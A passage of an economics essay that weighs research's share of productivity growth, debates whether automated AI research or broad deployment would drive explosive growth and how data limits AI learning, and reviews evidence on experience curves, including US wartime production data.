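Spillovers are the most uncertain part of the accounts. Private research has about three times the budget of public research in the US, yet Erdil and Barnett's accounts credit each with 0.2 points of growth. If a private dollar contributed as much as a public one, private research would account for 0.6 points and all research for 0.8, the whole of total factor productivity growth. This is probably too high, because firms choose projects for profit and not for their benefit to others. But Fieldhouse and Mertens estimate returns of 140% to 210% on government research outside defence, far above the 30%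 that the bureau has assumed for private research, so the share of growth credited to research depends heavily on the rate of return an economist chooses.

*Allocative Efficiency and the Returns to Innovation* (2026) compares the costs of research by firms with less than 5% of their market with its benefits to society. Without technology spillovers, the costs exceed the benefits for 97% of this research if firms compete on quantity, and for 91% if they compete on price. With a standard estimate of the spillovers, the benefits exceed the costs for 99.7% of the research by the firms that generate them.

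The table starts from Erdil and Barnett's count and changes one assumption in each row, except that the last row combines two changes.

| Way of counting research | Points a year | Share of growth in output per hour |
|---|---|---|
| Erdil and Barnett's count | 0.40 | 21% |
| Public research at a fifth of productivity growth | 0.36 | 19% |
| Including firms' returns on their own research | 0.50 | 26% |
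| Including the capital deepening that research causes | 0.67 | 35% |
| Private research worth as much per dollar as public | 0.80 | 42% |
| All productivity growth from research, including the capital deepening it causes | 1.33 | 70% |

National accounts also miss research benefits that cross borders. *The Effects of U.S. Public R&D on Global Growth* (De Souza, Fieldhouse and colleagues, 2026) studies how changes in US research budgets affect productivity at home and abroad. Foreign research presumably helps American firms too, but the US accounts have no line for this benefit. It ends up in the residual, along with whatever American firms learn by producing.

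### The residual and learning by doing

Erdil and Barnett attribute about 0.4 points of productivity growth to research and leave as much unexplained. The unexplained part is not evidence for learning by doing, because it also contains influences such as economies of scale and the movement of resources between firms, and the Bureau of Labor Statistics does not estimate how much comes from production experience. Jones and Tonetti allow for another source in their accounts, the switch of tasks from labour to capital.

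Learning by doing could have contributed almost nothing, or more than 0.4 points if other changes lowered productivity over the same period. Only studies of particular factories and products can narrow this range, because economy-wide accounts don't measure experience.

### If ideas drive all long-run growth

Many growth economists would object to Erdil and Barnett's whole method. In models that build on the work of Romer and Charles Jones, machines and education raise output for a while, but long-run growth comes from new ideas.

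Nicholas Bloom, Jones and colleagues estimated in 2020 that, because new ideas are getting harder to find, the US must double its research effort every 13 years to keep output per person growing at a constant rate. The Foundation for American Innovation quotes this conclusion in *The limits to explosive growth* and argues that it seems to undercut forecasts of explosive growth. But the finding would undercut those forecasts only if research effort kept growing at about its historical pace, and automated researchers could multiply that effort far faster.

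Erdil and Barnett say the assumption that research causes all growth in total factor productivity is unsupported. But they accept it for the sake of argument and calculate that Bloom and colleagues' estimates imply an output elasticity of about 0.3 for research. At that elasticity, doubling research every 13 years raises output by 23% over each 13 years, or 1.6% a year. A hundredfold increase in research would eventually make output about four times as large, compared with 1.7 times on Erdil and Barnett's own estimate. A hundredfold increase in labour would make it 16 times as large. The elasticity for research would then be about the same as for capital and half that for labour.

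Proponents of this view also argue that productivity differs between countries and periods for many reasons that have little to do with research. This is true, but differences between countries mostly reflect how well each one uses existing ideas. A country that is behind can grow for decades by copying better methods, while countries at the frontier need new methods to keep growing.

Idea-based models can support the claim that new ideas drive growth, but they do not show how many of those ideas come from formal research. A foreman who finds a better way to arrange an assembly line has had a new idea, and other factories can copy it without paid research. Economists who use research spending or the number of researchers to explain all new ideas attribute the foreman's discovery to researchers.

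### Economic value and technological progress

Erdil and Barnett's critics say the essay doesn't clearly separate AI's value to the economy from its effect on technology. If AI systems took over all the work in today's shops, offices and factories but kept using today's methods, output could grow enormously without any technological progress. A cure for a common cancer would be a great advance even if it added little to measured output. Some critics add that research on chips, cyberattacks and weapons could change the balance of power between countries even if ordinary automation did more for growth.

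Barnett replied that the thesis is about output, and that automating research alone would raise output by much less than automating other labour broadly, even though technological progress remains essential. He added that progress depends on more than explicit research, because inventors need infrastructure, tools and other people's labour to run experiments, and new technologies need the same things to spread.

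This is a reasonable defence, but it describes a different kind of dependence from learning by doing. A laboratory waiting for a microscope needs a factory to make one, but it does not need to learn from the factory's experience or from other customers. If such shortages are what hold research back, AI could relieve them by automating the factories that supply laboratories, and customers would not have to use any technology for years first.

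Erdil and Barnett expect broad automation to be the main way AI speeds up medicine and technology at every stage, including after AI can do all research. Growth accounting supports this only weakly, because it measures how much research contributed while research budgets grew at their usual pace. It covers no period in which research suddenly became a hundred times larger. Erdil and Barnett also agree that a technology used only to automate all research would probably add at least a few percentage points to annual growth.

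### Whether research would be automated early or late

Erdil and Barnett also argue that AI will not automate research much before other work. They took 14 tasks of medical scientists from O*NET, a US survey of what people do in each occupation, and judged that only six need abstract reasoning alone. Only one of the five most important tasks, standardising drug doses and production methods, was among these six. The others included handling toxic materials safely and preparing tissue samples. They then had GPT-4.5, a language model from OpenAI, sort the tasks of 12 research occupations. It classified much of the work as requiring a physical presence or long, complicated work on a computer.

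They argue that an AI system that could do all of this could also do most other jobs, so large parts of the workforce would already have gone through disruptive waves of automation by the time research was fully automated. If so, a "country of geniuses" would not appear while the rest of the economy stayed as it was.

The argument is persuasive for medical scientists but much less so for AI researchers, who do almost all of their work on computers. Critics also point out that AI companies know this work better than any other, pay very high salaries for it and face little regulation. Mistakes matter less in research than in surgery, since one excellent idea can make up for many failures. Since the essay was published, AI has rapidly taken over more of Anthropic's research and development while US productivity has grown at close to its usual rate, which supports the critics.

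Erdil and Barnett also point to earlier automation in science. Software libraries and laboratory equipment have long done work that scientists once did by hand, yet science has not accelerated dramatically. This suggests that the remaining tasks limit the pace of science, much as a shortage of computing power might limit automated AI research.

*The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science* (Gamble, 2026) describes a similar pattern with today's AI. Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech surveyed 637 researchers in the US and UK, who reported saving about seven hours a week by using AI. Nearly half also had a growing backlog of hypotheses waiting for experiments. The survey is good evidence that reasoning alone is not enough, but because experiments are formal research, it does not show that researchers need products in customers' hands.

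### Why a surge in capabilities might not bring a surge in growth

In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?* (2026), the economists Benjamin Moll and Alex Imas say they think growth above 10% a year is extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years, by any route. They consider 4% to 5% a more reasonable baseline, while Amodei has suggested 10% to 15%. They do accept that an explosion in AI capabilities is already happening, and that a textbook growth model can produce explosive growth because automation removes labour as a bottleneck.

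They recommend thinking about how rich a country will be before thinking about its growth rate. An economy that grows by 4.7% a year doubles in 15 years, while one that grows by 16.6% a year becomes ten times as large in 15 years and a hundred times as large in 30.

Double-digit growth, in their view, requires five conditions to hold together:

- AI automates work quickly across the whole economy.
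- People keep spending heavily on the things that AI automates.
- Firms invest enough to produce the extra output, and somebody can buy it.
- Cyberattacks that use AI do not destroy much of the value.
- Automated research makes technology advance explosively.

The condition about spending can fail even if automation succeeds. As computers make some goods very cheap, people may spend a larger share of their income on things that AI cannot supply, such as personal care or scarce land. Suppose AI multiplies the output of goods that make up half the economy by a hundred and leaves the other half unchanged. If the elasticity of substitution between the two halves is 0.5, total output does not quite double. Over 15 years, output would grow about 4.7% a year.

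Erdil and Barnett's forecast depends on automation reaching most of the economy, so this is a problem for them as well as for people who expect research to drive everything. Epoch AI's growth model allows for such bottlenecks between tasks. In *AI and explosive growth redux*, growth above 30% a year requires AI to automate roughly 50% to 70% of tasks. Automating much smaller shares also speeds up growth in the model, though Epoch AI considers some of the model's results far too aggressive to be plausible.

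Moll has bet on his view against the philosopher William MacAskill. Under the terms in *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026), Moll wins if US real output per person does not rise by 15% or more within a year, measured against its previous peak, by the end of 2033. He staked $40,000 against MacAskill's $10,000, so MacAskill breaks even in expectation if the chance of such growth is 20%. Moll would still win if growth reached 12% a year, a rate that he and Imas consider extremely unlikely.

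The latest US figures are compatible with all of these views. Reuters' *US third-quarter worker productivity revised sharply higher* (December 2026) reported that output per hour grew at an annualised rate of 4.9% between July and September, up from a first estimate of 3.6%. Quarterly figures are volatile, and growth over the whole year was 2.4%, up from a first estimate of 2.1% in the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*. Output per hour in the closely related private nonfarm series grew by an average of 2.7% a year from 2000 to 2007, before today's AI existed. Total factor productivity, which should rise if AI is making the economy better at using its workers and machines, grew by only 0.8% in 2025, slightly less than its average since 1987.

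## The case that AI must be used in the world to become capable

Erdil and Barnett doubt that automated research would raise output much while people still did most ordinary work. Tom Reed, a former researcher at the AI policy institute GovAI, doubts that it would even make AI able to do that work. He accepts that AI may soon take over AI research. But he expects systems that improve themselves inside a data centre to get better at tests without getting much better at running a company or designing a drone, because they would have no real problems of that kind to practise on. He named his essay after Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

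### Practice, data and markets

Reed starts from the claim that it is impossible to get good at most things without practice. As evidence, he points out that AI companies train their models by buying large numbers of reinforcement learning environments, simulated workplaces in which a model repeatedly attempts a task and a program scores each attempt. He cites Mechanize, which builds these environments, as saying that one engineer spends about a week on an environment to correct a single failure in a leading model. Companies would probably not pay for this if practice at one task improved models at most others.

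To practise a job, a model needs tasks from that job or records of people doing it, and Reed thinks AI companies have neither for most jobs. People write a lot about negotiation and management, but mostly descriptions and advice that leave out the steps of the work. DeepMind's AlphaZero mastered chess by playing against itself, and Reed compares training a model on this material to training AlphaZero on chess commentary alone. Programming is the main exception because programmers publish their code. Reed guesses that if the internet had never existed, it would take tens of billions of hours of human labour to get AI to write code as well as it does today, and he thinks AI companies are in that position for most other kinds of work.

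For this reason, he does not expect better sample efficiency to solve the problem. Sample efficiency describes how little data a learner needs to acquire a skill, and even a thousandfold improvement is useless without data. But few jobs leave a learner with nothing to learn from. A new employee usually arrives without records of the job and learns it from general knowledge, a manual and some weeks of supervised work. An AI system that learnt as efficiently would still need access to the workplace, but it might not need much time there.

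Reed also doubts that AI companies can simulate the missing data. Automated researchers that had never seen a task done well could not tell whether a simulation taught the right lessons. His example is SWE-bench, a test in which models fix bugs in real software projects. The people who maintain those projects would reject almost half of the fixes that automatic graders accept, so a model's score can rise more than its usefulness. If automatic graders err this often in programming, where a computer can test the code by running it, they would presumably do worse at judging restaurants or political campaigns.

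His more speculative reason is that some facts do not exist until people make choices in a market. He takes the idea from the economist Friedrich Hayek and notes that Ludwig von Mises had it earlier. For example, a company may want to know how many families would pay $300 a month for a household robot. Most families have never thought about it and will only find out once they have seen the robot and heard from their neighbours. Until then, even a very intelligent simulator has no answer to look up. The argument is strongest for new products, since shops already hold records of billions of past purchases. It also applies to human firms, so it limits how fast anyone can learn what customers want, but it gives no reason why AI would learn this more slowly than people.

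Reed concludes that AI will become superhuman outside programming mainly through use across the economy. He allows that an AI company could instead build its own factories and hire workers to wear cameras and motion sensors, but he thinks this would be very expensive and would still tie the company's progress to the physical economy.

### Learning on the job

Reed credits earlier versions of his view to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel and to Herbie Bradley, an AI researcher. Patel (2025), in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, calls his version a "broadly deployed intelligence explosion". He describes a dinner at which a biologist said part of her work was deciding whether a dot on a slide was a macrophage, a type of immune cell, or only looked like one. An AI researcher answered that a model could easily be trained to do this. Patel thinks this misses why people are valuable. Each laboratory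 prepares its slides in its own way, and a job involves a hundred such small judgements a day, so building a training programme for each would not be worthwhile, whereas people learn to make them as they work.

He therefore expects future progress to come mainly from continual learning, the ability to keep learning on the job after training. In a version he credits to the researcher Beren Millidge, many AI agents would do different jobs, and their developer would regularly merge what they had learnt into one central model. An AI system could then pass its experience on to all its copies, whereas a surgeon can't pass 20 years of experience on to a thousand colleagues.

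Patel thinks the main thing holding AI back is the lack of an algorithm that lets it learn like a person, not slow adoption. He thinks experience will matter once somebody has found that algorithm. He expects firms to then take on AI workers faster than they hire people, since an AI could read a company's files in minutes. He expects human-level continual learning to take another 5 to 10 years.

One reply is that automated researchers could find the algorithm much sooner. Patel calls this "super implausible" because they would have to solve a problem that has defeated people for most of a century while lacking a child's ability to learn. But researchers can build a machine with abilities they lack. AlphaZero's designers, for example, could not play chess nearly as well as it does. A reader of Davidson's essay on data raised a better version of Patel's objection, which is that research is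 itself a kind of learning. Researchers have to keep updating their sense of which ideas are promising as the field moves, and a system that needs huge amounts of data to update may fall behind.

Bradley warns against assuming that AI can improve inside AI companies without depending on the outside world. Reed also credits him with pointing out that jobs may change as AI enters them. If AI drafts all of a law firm's contracts, the lawyers do other work, and last year's recordings of their work no longer show what AI has to learn next.

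### How far today's AI is from human learning

Patel estimates in *The data black hole at the center of AI* that a person hears and reads about 2,000 words an hour, or roughly 200 million tokens by adulthood. Leading models train on tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens. A model trained on 10 trillion would have seen 50,000 times as much language as the person, and one trained on 200 trillion would have seen a million times as much.

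Some people expect larger models to close this gap, because larger models need less data to reach the same performance. Patel tests the idea with a formula from a DeepMind study known as Chinchilla, in which a model's prediction error is

error = E + A / N^0.34 + B / D^0.28

N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model), D is the number of training tokens, and E, A and B are constants. If a developer splits computing power optimally between N and D, the term for size is about 82% as large as the term for data. An infinitely large model would remove the term for size, so the term for data could be 1.82 times as large with the same total error. That would cut the data needed by a factor of 1.82^(1/0.28), or about 8.5, which Patel rounds to ten. Both figures are far smaller than a gap of 50,000 or more, so today's methods cannot reach human sample efficiency through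 size alone.

He also answers the objection that evolution did the equivalent of training for us. The human genome holds about 3 gigabytes, of which only 1% to 2% codes for proteins, while a leading model takes up terabytes. Evolution may have found a good way of learning, but the genome is too small to hold what a model learns in training. Sensory data does not explain the gap either, since deaf and blind people receive far less of it and are no less intelligent.

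Patel concludes that people learn in a fundamentally different way from current models. Tom Davidson estimates the gap in learning efficiency at a factor of 100,000 to a million. He finds this encouraging because the human brain proves that a far more efficient learner is possible, but we can't infer from the brain how long researchers would take to find one.

### What transfers between tasks

In *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (Forethought, 2026), Davidson replies to arguments like Reed's. He expects AI to develop in roughly three periods. First, companies keep scaling up their models until AI matches people at AI research. Then a software intelligence explosion happens inside a data centre. Finally, AI learns thousands of specific jobs from data about each. Reed's argument assumes that AI will still need about as much data as it does today when this last period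 begins, but Davidson thinks AI will by then have invented a much better way to learn.

His main argument rests on the difference between a trained network and the algorithm that trained it. A network trained on chess is bad at Go, but the AlphaZero algorithm can train a new network to master either game. Researchers developed the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, for text, but it also works for sound, images and robot control. The human brain evolved for hunting and gathering but can learn string theory. So even if the network that emerged from an explosion could not do an accountant's job, its learning algorithm might let it learn the job quickly.

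The distinction is correct and answers a common objection, but the examples support two different claims. The Transformer shows that a design can carry over to new kinds of data, but not that it can then learn from little data. Robot developers still need enormous amounts. Lorica (2026), in *Something changed in how AI gets fed*, reports that one company trained its robots on more than a million hours of human video. The human brain does show efficient learning that carries over, but evolution tested brains against the physical world and they turned out to work for symbols. Davidson needs the reverse, a learner developed on symbols that works in the physical world.

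Reed, by contrast, uses evolution to argue that nobody can perfect an algorithm for continual learning without a varied set of real problems to try it on, as evolution had. Davidson answers that a data centre can provide many varied problems. Researchers could develop a learner on mathematics and programming, then see how fast it learns World of Warcraft, specialist accounting software or an old government computer system. If it does well on all of these, and on a few real jobs added as a check, the step to other real jobs is probably not much larger.

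This seems a good answer for office work, much of which already takes place on a screen, but it is less convincing for work whose results a computer cannot check. The method can show that a system quickly learns to do whatever its graders reward. In a job such as management, however, companies would first need a grader that recognises good work, which is Reed's original complaint. Davidson's proposal to include some real tasks partly answers him, and it would also make development depend a little on deployment from the start.

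He suggests several ways AI might become more sample-efficient. Models can already learn a task from examples in their prompt with far less data than they need in training, and he expects an explosion to improve this ability greatly. AI could also generate its own practice material from a few real cases. He is unsure whether training from scratch will ever be as sample-efficient as human learning, and says it is unclear how much it has improved so far. He is confident that some combination of these approaches will work, largely because of how much research an explosion would allow.

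### Two slowdowns that Davidson accepts

Davidson accepts that AI would find it harder to improve itself once it moved beyond what people know. One reason is what he calls the "paradigm tax". AI will first match people at AI research with the help of millions of human-written posts, tutorials and programs about current techniques. Once it invents something as important as the Transformer, no such material will exist for the new technique. AI could describe the invention in a paper, but a system that learns inefficiently needs thousands of varied examples to master an idea, and somebody has to produce them. AI might therefore be worse than people at using the techniques it invents, even if it matches them on existing ones.

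The other slowdown comes from the "human-quality ceiling", the level of the best data that companies can easily get from human experts or from things people have made. Companies have improved their data by filtering out poor text and hiring better experts. Davidson cites reports that OpenAI paid more than 100 former investment bankers about $150 an hour to build financial models as training examples. Above the ceiling there are no better experts to hire, so AI would have to make better data itself, for instance by thinking at length about each example. This is harder but possible, because people can set and check problems they cannot solve.

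It also affects estimates of r, the returns parameter that determines whether progress accelerates. Davidson thinks better data may account for much of what researchers have measured as better algorithms. If the easy improvements in data end near human level, forecasts based on past progress are too optimistic.

He argues that neither slowdown would stop an explosion from accelerating, because each makes every step harder by about the same proportion. In an example from Forethought, AI takes four months to get from human level to somewhat superhuman and one more month to reach superintelligence. If every step takes 50% longer, the times become six months and six weeks, so progress still speeds up.

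The conclusion depends on the penalty staying the same. In this example, the acceleration would disappear only if the second step took six times as long as planned, compared with one and a half times for the first. But when r is close to 1, a small increase in the penalty is enough. With the value of 1.07 that Tadepalli estimated for efficiency, each doubling of software takes about 4% less time than the last, so a penalty that grew by 5% with each doubling would stop the acceleration. A growing penalty is plausible, because later techniques may well be further from anything people have written about. Davidson would be surprised if these slowdowns made the explosion take more than twice as long.

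### 300 years of experience in four months

After the explosion, AI would still need data about ordinary jobs. Davidson suggests that 1,000 people in each job could record their screens and wear head cameras, which would give AI 300 years of experience within four months. His figure is right if he means working years, since 1,000 people working for a third of a year adds up to about 333 years. At 40 hours a week, they would record roughly 700,000 hours per job.

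The whole plan would be much larger than anything companies do today. If the economy has 1,000 distinct jobs, the plan would need a million people and 700 million hours of video, about 700 times what Lorica's robot company used. Paying each person an extra $20 an hour would cost $14 billion, which is small compared with the revenue from an AI system that could do most jobs.

Companies have already started, on a small scale, to collect videos of people's work for training robots. *Bengaluru market vendors hired to train AI robots that could replace them* (Kava, 2026) describes how Instawork, a San Francisco staffing company, pays stallholders to film their work with cameras on their heads. *In the Race for Robot Training Data* (Shao, 2026) reports that Memories.ai, a start-up, pays gig workers for similar videos, and that the company says its customers include three leading AI companies.

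It is less clear how much of a job such recordings can teach. Lorica notes that every system that learns from human video needs substantial machinery to turn it into something a robot can use. In an interview for Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race*, Reed imagined every employee of the chipmaker TSMC wearing a camera and explaining their work aloud. He suspects that AI would first need months of such data, that the first attempt would fail, and that researchers would then have to learn how to use this new kind of data. He thinks many small delays like these would add several years. Peter McIntyre, whose company builds training environments for AI companies, told Transformer that recordings of experts are probably too unstructured for today's methods. This evidence is about current AI, but Davidson's plan assumes an AI that can learn from messy data as people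 do.

His arithmetic also treats 1,000 people over four months as equivalent to one person over 300 years, which is true only for some kinds of experience. Recording more people gives AI more variety, such as rare customers and unusual faults, but only from the same four months. Filming a thousand Kansas wheat farmers from January to April would not capture a harvest. A manager who decides to build a factory may wait years to learn whether it was a good idea, so the recordings would show the decision without its result. Recordings also can't show what would have happened if AI had done something else, so AI would need to try the work and make its own mistakes.

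Old records could make up for some of this, because a company's files contain past decisions and their results. AI could read 20 years of these files in a few days if the company let it.

### Whether firms would share their data

Davidson sees this as the larger uncertainty. A company's knowledge of its own work often protects it from competitors, and an AI system trained on its files could end up being used by all of them. He notes that AI vendors now win business customers by promising never to train on their data.

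Davidson thinks AI companies could overcome this with money. AI trained on a firm's data might create far more value across the economy than the firm could ever earn, so the AI company could offer the firm more than its expected future profits. Or the two could agree that the resulting AI will work only for that firm. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, describes a start-up, Noeri, that has raised $110 million to build specialised models on the data of separate organisations. Davidson expects exclusive deals to be a slower route than pooling data, because each system learns from only one firm.

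A footnote to the Forethought essay shows how a deal could fail even if everyone would gain from it. Three companies in the sandwich industry each earn $1 a year. If all three sell their data to an AI company, the industry earns $9. If only two sell, the industry earns $5, but the third company takes $4 of it because it owns the only data the AI still lacks. The two sellers are left with $1 between them, down from $2. If all three sell and split the $9 equally, each gets $3, but any of them could get $4 by being the only one to refuse. So each has a reason to hold out, and the sale may never happen. Davidson doesn't know how realistic this is.

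There is already a market for some of this data. Stenlund (2026), in *AI-bolag vill ha dina jobbmejl*, reports that technology companies pay large sums for firms' internal documents, emails and chats. Newsroom America's *WIRED Reports Data Brokers Pitching Corporate Files to AI Labs* (2026) reports that brokers have offered one-off fees of $350,000 to $1.8 million. Some firms will probably sell, but these fees are far below the future profits of a successful company. The firms that accept them probably do not regard the records as their main advantage, or are in no position to refuse.

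Employees may also object. Meta told its American staff in April 2026 that it would record their mouse movements, keystrokes and screens to train AI agents. Token Runner's *Teaching AI to Do Your Job* (2026) reports that more than 1,800 employees signed a petition in response. A hospital or an insurer may well meet more resistance than a company that builds AI.

Davidson thinks that once one company in an industry adopted AI, competition would soon force the others to do the same. He guesses that in competitive industries AI would learn to do most work within a year of the explosion. The guess assumes that an explosion has happened, and it is little help in predicting what would happen in hospitals, schools and government offices, which face less competition and often stricter privacy rules.

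### Deployment after the explosion or during it

In Davidson's last period, AI would enter firms, watch people work and gradually take over, which is itself deployment. He and Reed therefore agree that AI needs some contact with ordinary jobs before it can do them well, but disagree about when and for how long. Davidson thinks AI could become superhuman at learning first and then need only months of contact. Reed thinks AI needs the contact to become that good at learning, and expects it to take years.

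Reed and Davidson are closer on the period before an explosion. Reed told Transformer that AI research requires many skills that take experience, such as choosing which experiments to run and managing huge computing clusters. Davidson agrees that a lack of data on such skills could significantly delay the automation of AI research. But AI companies do this work themselves every day, so they could collect the data without any customers.

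The order matters to people outside the AI companies. If Davidson is right, one company could own a system that learns better than any person before most of the economy had changed much. If Reed is right, AI would master one industry after another in public, and firms and countries with good industrial data would have a strong bargaining position. Reed thinks they have more power than they realise, and cites Ukraine as a country already using it.

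A test could distinguish the two views well before an explosion. Researchers could develop a learning method entirely on digital tasks, give it a few weeks of recordings from an unfamiliar job, and see how well it did that job for a real employer. Success across several unrelated jobs would be strong evidence for Davidson's view. If the method learnt new software quickly but still needed thousands of hours for each physical or managerial job, Reed's account would look much more likely.

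## Whether production experience makes costs fall

Reed, Erdil and Barnett all count production and use among the causes of progress. The best-known evidence for this from older industries is the experience curve, but it supports their view only if experience itself makes costs fall. Thompson ranks the pattern among the best documented in economics but argues that there is too little direct evidence that it comes from organisations learning. The Boston Consulting Group built its business on the curve without such evidence, writing in 1968 that costs fall by 20% to 30% with each doubling of cumulative production, "without limit".

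### A learning rate with no learning

What's New Under the Sun's *How useful are learning curves, really?* gives an example in which experience has no effect on costs. Suppose solar panels get 20% cheaper every two years because of advances in basic science, regardless of how many panels the industry makes. Manufacturers pass on the whole saving, and customers buy twice as many each time the price falls by 20%.

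| Year | Cost (1976 = 100) | Output over two years (megawatts) | Cumulative production (megawatts) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1976 | 100 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| 1978 | 80 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| 1980 | 64 | 0.8 | 1.6 |
| 1982 | 51 | 1.6 | 3.2 |
| 1984 | 41 | 3.2 | 6.4 |

In a hypothetical market, solar panels become cheaper for reasons unrelated to production experience, and customers then buy more of them. If cost falls by 20% with every doubling of cumulative production, the points lie on a straight line on logarithmic scales. An analyst would report a learning rate of 20%, the same as the real figure for solar panels, but a government that paid for extra panels to push costs down would get no reduction.

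The 20% learning rate in this example depends as much on the customers as on the science. If customers had bought four times as many panels after each price cut, cumulative production would have quadrupled every two years, and the same fall in cost would have given a learning rate of about 11%.

### Nordhaus's model

Real costs probably depend on both experience and other things. William Nordhaus, the Yale economist who shared the 2018 Nobel prize with Romer, published a model of this mixture in 2014. Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer (2020), in *Can stimulating demand drive costs down?*, set it out in two equations. The first describes cost:

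c = c0 · Z^(−b) · e^(−a·t)

Here Z is cumulative production and b is the true effect of experience, as in Wright's law. The new term, with the rate a, makes cost fall steadily with time t whether or not anybody produces anything. The other equation describes demand:

Q = D0 · c^(−ε) · e^(d·t)

Q is the quantity that customers buy, ε is the percentage by which sales rise when the price falls by 1%, and d is the rate at which sales would grow at a constant price, for instance because the population is growing. If production grows steadily, an analyst who plots cost against cumulative production will measure this exponent:

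measured exponent = (a + b·d) / (ε·a + d)

It equals the true exponent b only if a is zero, so that nothing except experience lowers costs.

Suppose that a product gets 3% cheaper each year for reasons unrelated to its own production, that demand would grow by 10% a year at a constant price, and that a 1% price cut raises sales by 1%. Suppose also that experience has a small effect, with a true exponent b of 0.1, so that each doubling of cumulative production cuts the cost by about 7%. The exponent measured from the historical record would then be 0.04 / 0.13, or 0.31, which corresponds to a learning rate of 19%. A government that relied on this estimate and paid for one extra doubling of production would expect the cost to fall by 19%, but it would fall by only about 7%.

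The bias arises even if customers don't respond to price. If ε is zero in the same example, the measured exponent is b + a/d, or 0.4, and the apparent learning rate rises to 24%. Sales growth and cost declines with unrelated causes are enough to produce a straight line.

Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer also describe a simulation that Thompson published in 2012. He made costs depend only on time and on random shocks that persisted from one period to the next, and let sales rise as prices fell. In the usual regressions, experience still appeared to lower costs.

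### Why time and experience are hard to separate

A regression on both time and cumulative production can show how much of the fall in cost goes with each only if the two move differently, which they rarely do. Devendra Sahal pointed out in 1979 that a steady time trend is equivalent to Wright's law when cumulative production grows at a steady rate. If cost falls at a steady rate m and cumulative production grows at a steady rate r, the exponent in Wright's law is m/r.

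Lafond and colleagues (2017) studied 51 products and technologies and found that this identity holds closely for most of them. For solar panels, the logarithm of price fell by 0.121 a year while the logarithm of cumulative production grew by 0.318 a year. Dividing the first rate by the second gives 0.38, and regressing cost on experience gives the same figure, so the regression adds almost no information beyond the two growth rates.

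Some of the learning rates calculated this way are hard to believe. The price of sodium fell by about 1.3% a year while its cumulative production grew by about 1.2% a year, which implies a learning rate of 56%. Lafond and colleagues had to estimate each product's output before records began, which they note raises the exponent for slow-growing products. Still, it is easier to believe that costs fell slowly over time than that they would more than halve with each doubling of cumulative production.

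Booms and slumps in production do little to separate the effect of experience from that of time, because each year adds only a little to a large cumulative total. Lafond and colleagues derive an approximation showing that if production grows by about 10% a year with random ups and downs, the growth of cumulative production varies less than a quarter as much as the growth of annual production.

They also tested how well each variable predicts costs. For each product, they fitted two models to six years of data, one in which cost depends on experience and one in which it falls by a constant percentage each year. They then used each model to forecast the cost in every later year on record. They gave the experience model the actual figures for later production, which a real forecaster would not have, but it still did only slightly better. When one model forecast too high a cost, the other usually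 did too, and by a similar amount. Béla Nagy and colleagues had found much the same in 2013 with a similar set of products. In 2008, Stephan Alberth had found the experience model far better, but he used different data and a different method.

These forecasting comparisons can't show whether production experience causes costs to fall, because the two models make the same predictions as long as production grows at its usual pace. Their predictions would differ only if production stalled or jumped. If AI sped up research while factories kept to their old pace, the usual relation between research and production would change, so decades of good forecasts from either model are little guide to what would happen.

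Regressions that include both experience and a time trend have mostly given unstable estimates. When Nordhaus added a time trend to his regressions, the estimated effect of experience often changed more than tenfold. Maryse Papineau found in 2006 that adding one greatly reduced the effect of experience on the cost of renewable energy. Patrik Söderholm and Thomas Sundqvist got similar results in 2007, except where they also included spending on research. In those regressions, the time trend tended to absorb the effect of research, and the effect of experience stayed fairly stable. This weakly suggests that the time trend in other studies partly reflects the effect of research.

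### Wartime production as a natural experiment

An ideal experiment would multiply the production of randomly chosen technologies and later cut it to very little, to separate the effect of experience from the effect of time. Nobody has done this, but the American war effort from 1940 to 1945 came fairly close.

US defence spending rose almost thirtyfold between 1940 and 1942, and the country made about two-thirds of the war equipment produced by both sides. Orders depended mainly on the fighting. The government's criteria for awarding contracts included price in 1940, but a list issued in March 1942 had only three: fast delivery, keeping the best factories free for the hardest work, and choosing firms that needed the least new machinery. A review board that the War Department appointed in 1943 noted that "the criterion is not low costs but victory". Falling costs therefore influenced production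 much less than they do in an ordinary market.

Ford began making its M-20 armoured car in May 1943, reached about 400 a month by September and cut output steeply the following spring, but the labour hours per car kept falling more or less continuously. This suggests that labour hours depended more on how many cars Ford had already made than on how many it was making at the time. Mishina, however, found that labour productivity at Boeing's Seattle factory stopped improving once Boeing scaled production down, and he rejected cumulative production as the cause of the improvement. Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer report that his finding does not hold across their wider set of products.

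They assembled three datasets:

- Monthly labour hours per unit for 152 products or product lines, of which 124 were aircraft, 23 came from Ford's archives and 5 were types of ship.
- The total cost per unit of 523 military products, at one early and one late date. Greenwald found the costs in a formerly classified handbook in the US National Archives.
- Monthly indices of the prices that branches of the War Department paid under their contracts, from January 1942 to August 1945.

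Their main regression, in its simplest form, is

change in log cost = α + β · (change in log experience) + random error

The constant α is the time trend, the amount by which cost changes each month even if experience stays constant. The coefficient β is the effect of experience and corresponds to −b in Wright's law. The researchers assume that both are the same for every product in a dataset.

In the data on labour hours, cost fell by an average of 6.6% a month and experience grew by 20.1% a month, both in logarithmic units. The regression gave a time trend of −2.2% a month and a coefficient on experience (β) of −0.217. Experience therefore accounts for about 4.4 of the 6.6 points (0.217 × 20.1), and the time trend accounts for the other 2.2.

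| Dataset | Average monthly fall in cost | Learning rate after allowing for time | Share of the fall due to the time trend | Share due to experience |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labour hours per unit | 6.6% | 14% | 33% | 67% |
| Total cost per unit | 0.8% | 4% | 60% | 40% |
| Contract prices | 0.8% | 7% | 54% | 46% |

In the published version of their paper, *Can Stimulating Demand Drive Costs Down?* (*Journal of Economic History*, 2022), Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer still conclude that experience and the time trend mattered about equally in the wartime fall in costs. Once they had allowed for both, monthly output made almost no difference. This weakens one rival explanation, that costs fell because bigger operations are cheaper to run.

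The estimates were also steadier than in peacetime studies. For most of the 118 series of labour hours that were long enough for separate regressions, adding a time trend made little difference to the estimated effect of experience.

### How firm the wartime shares are

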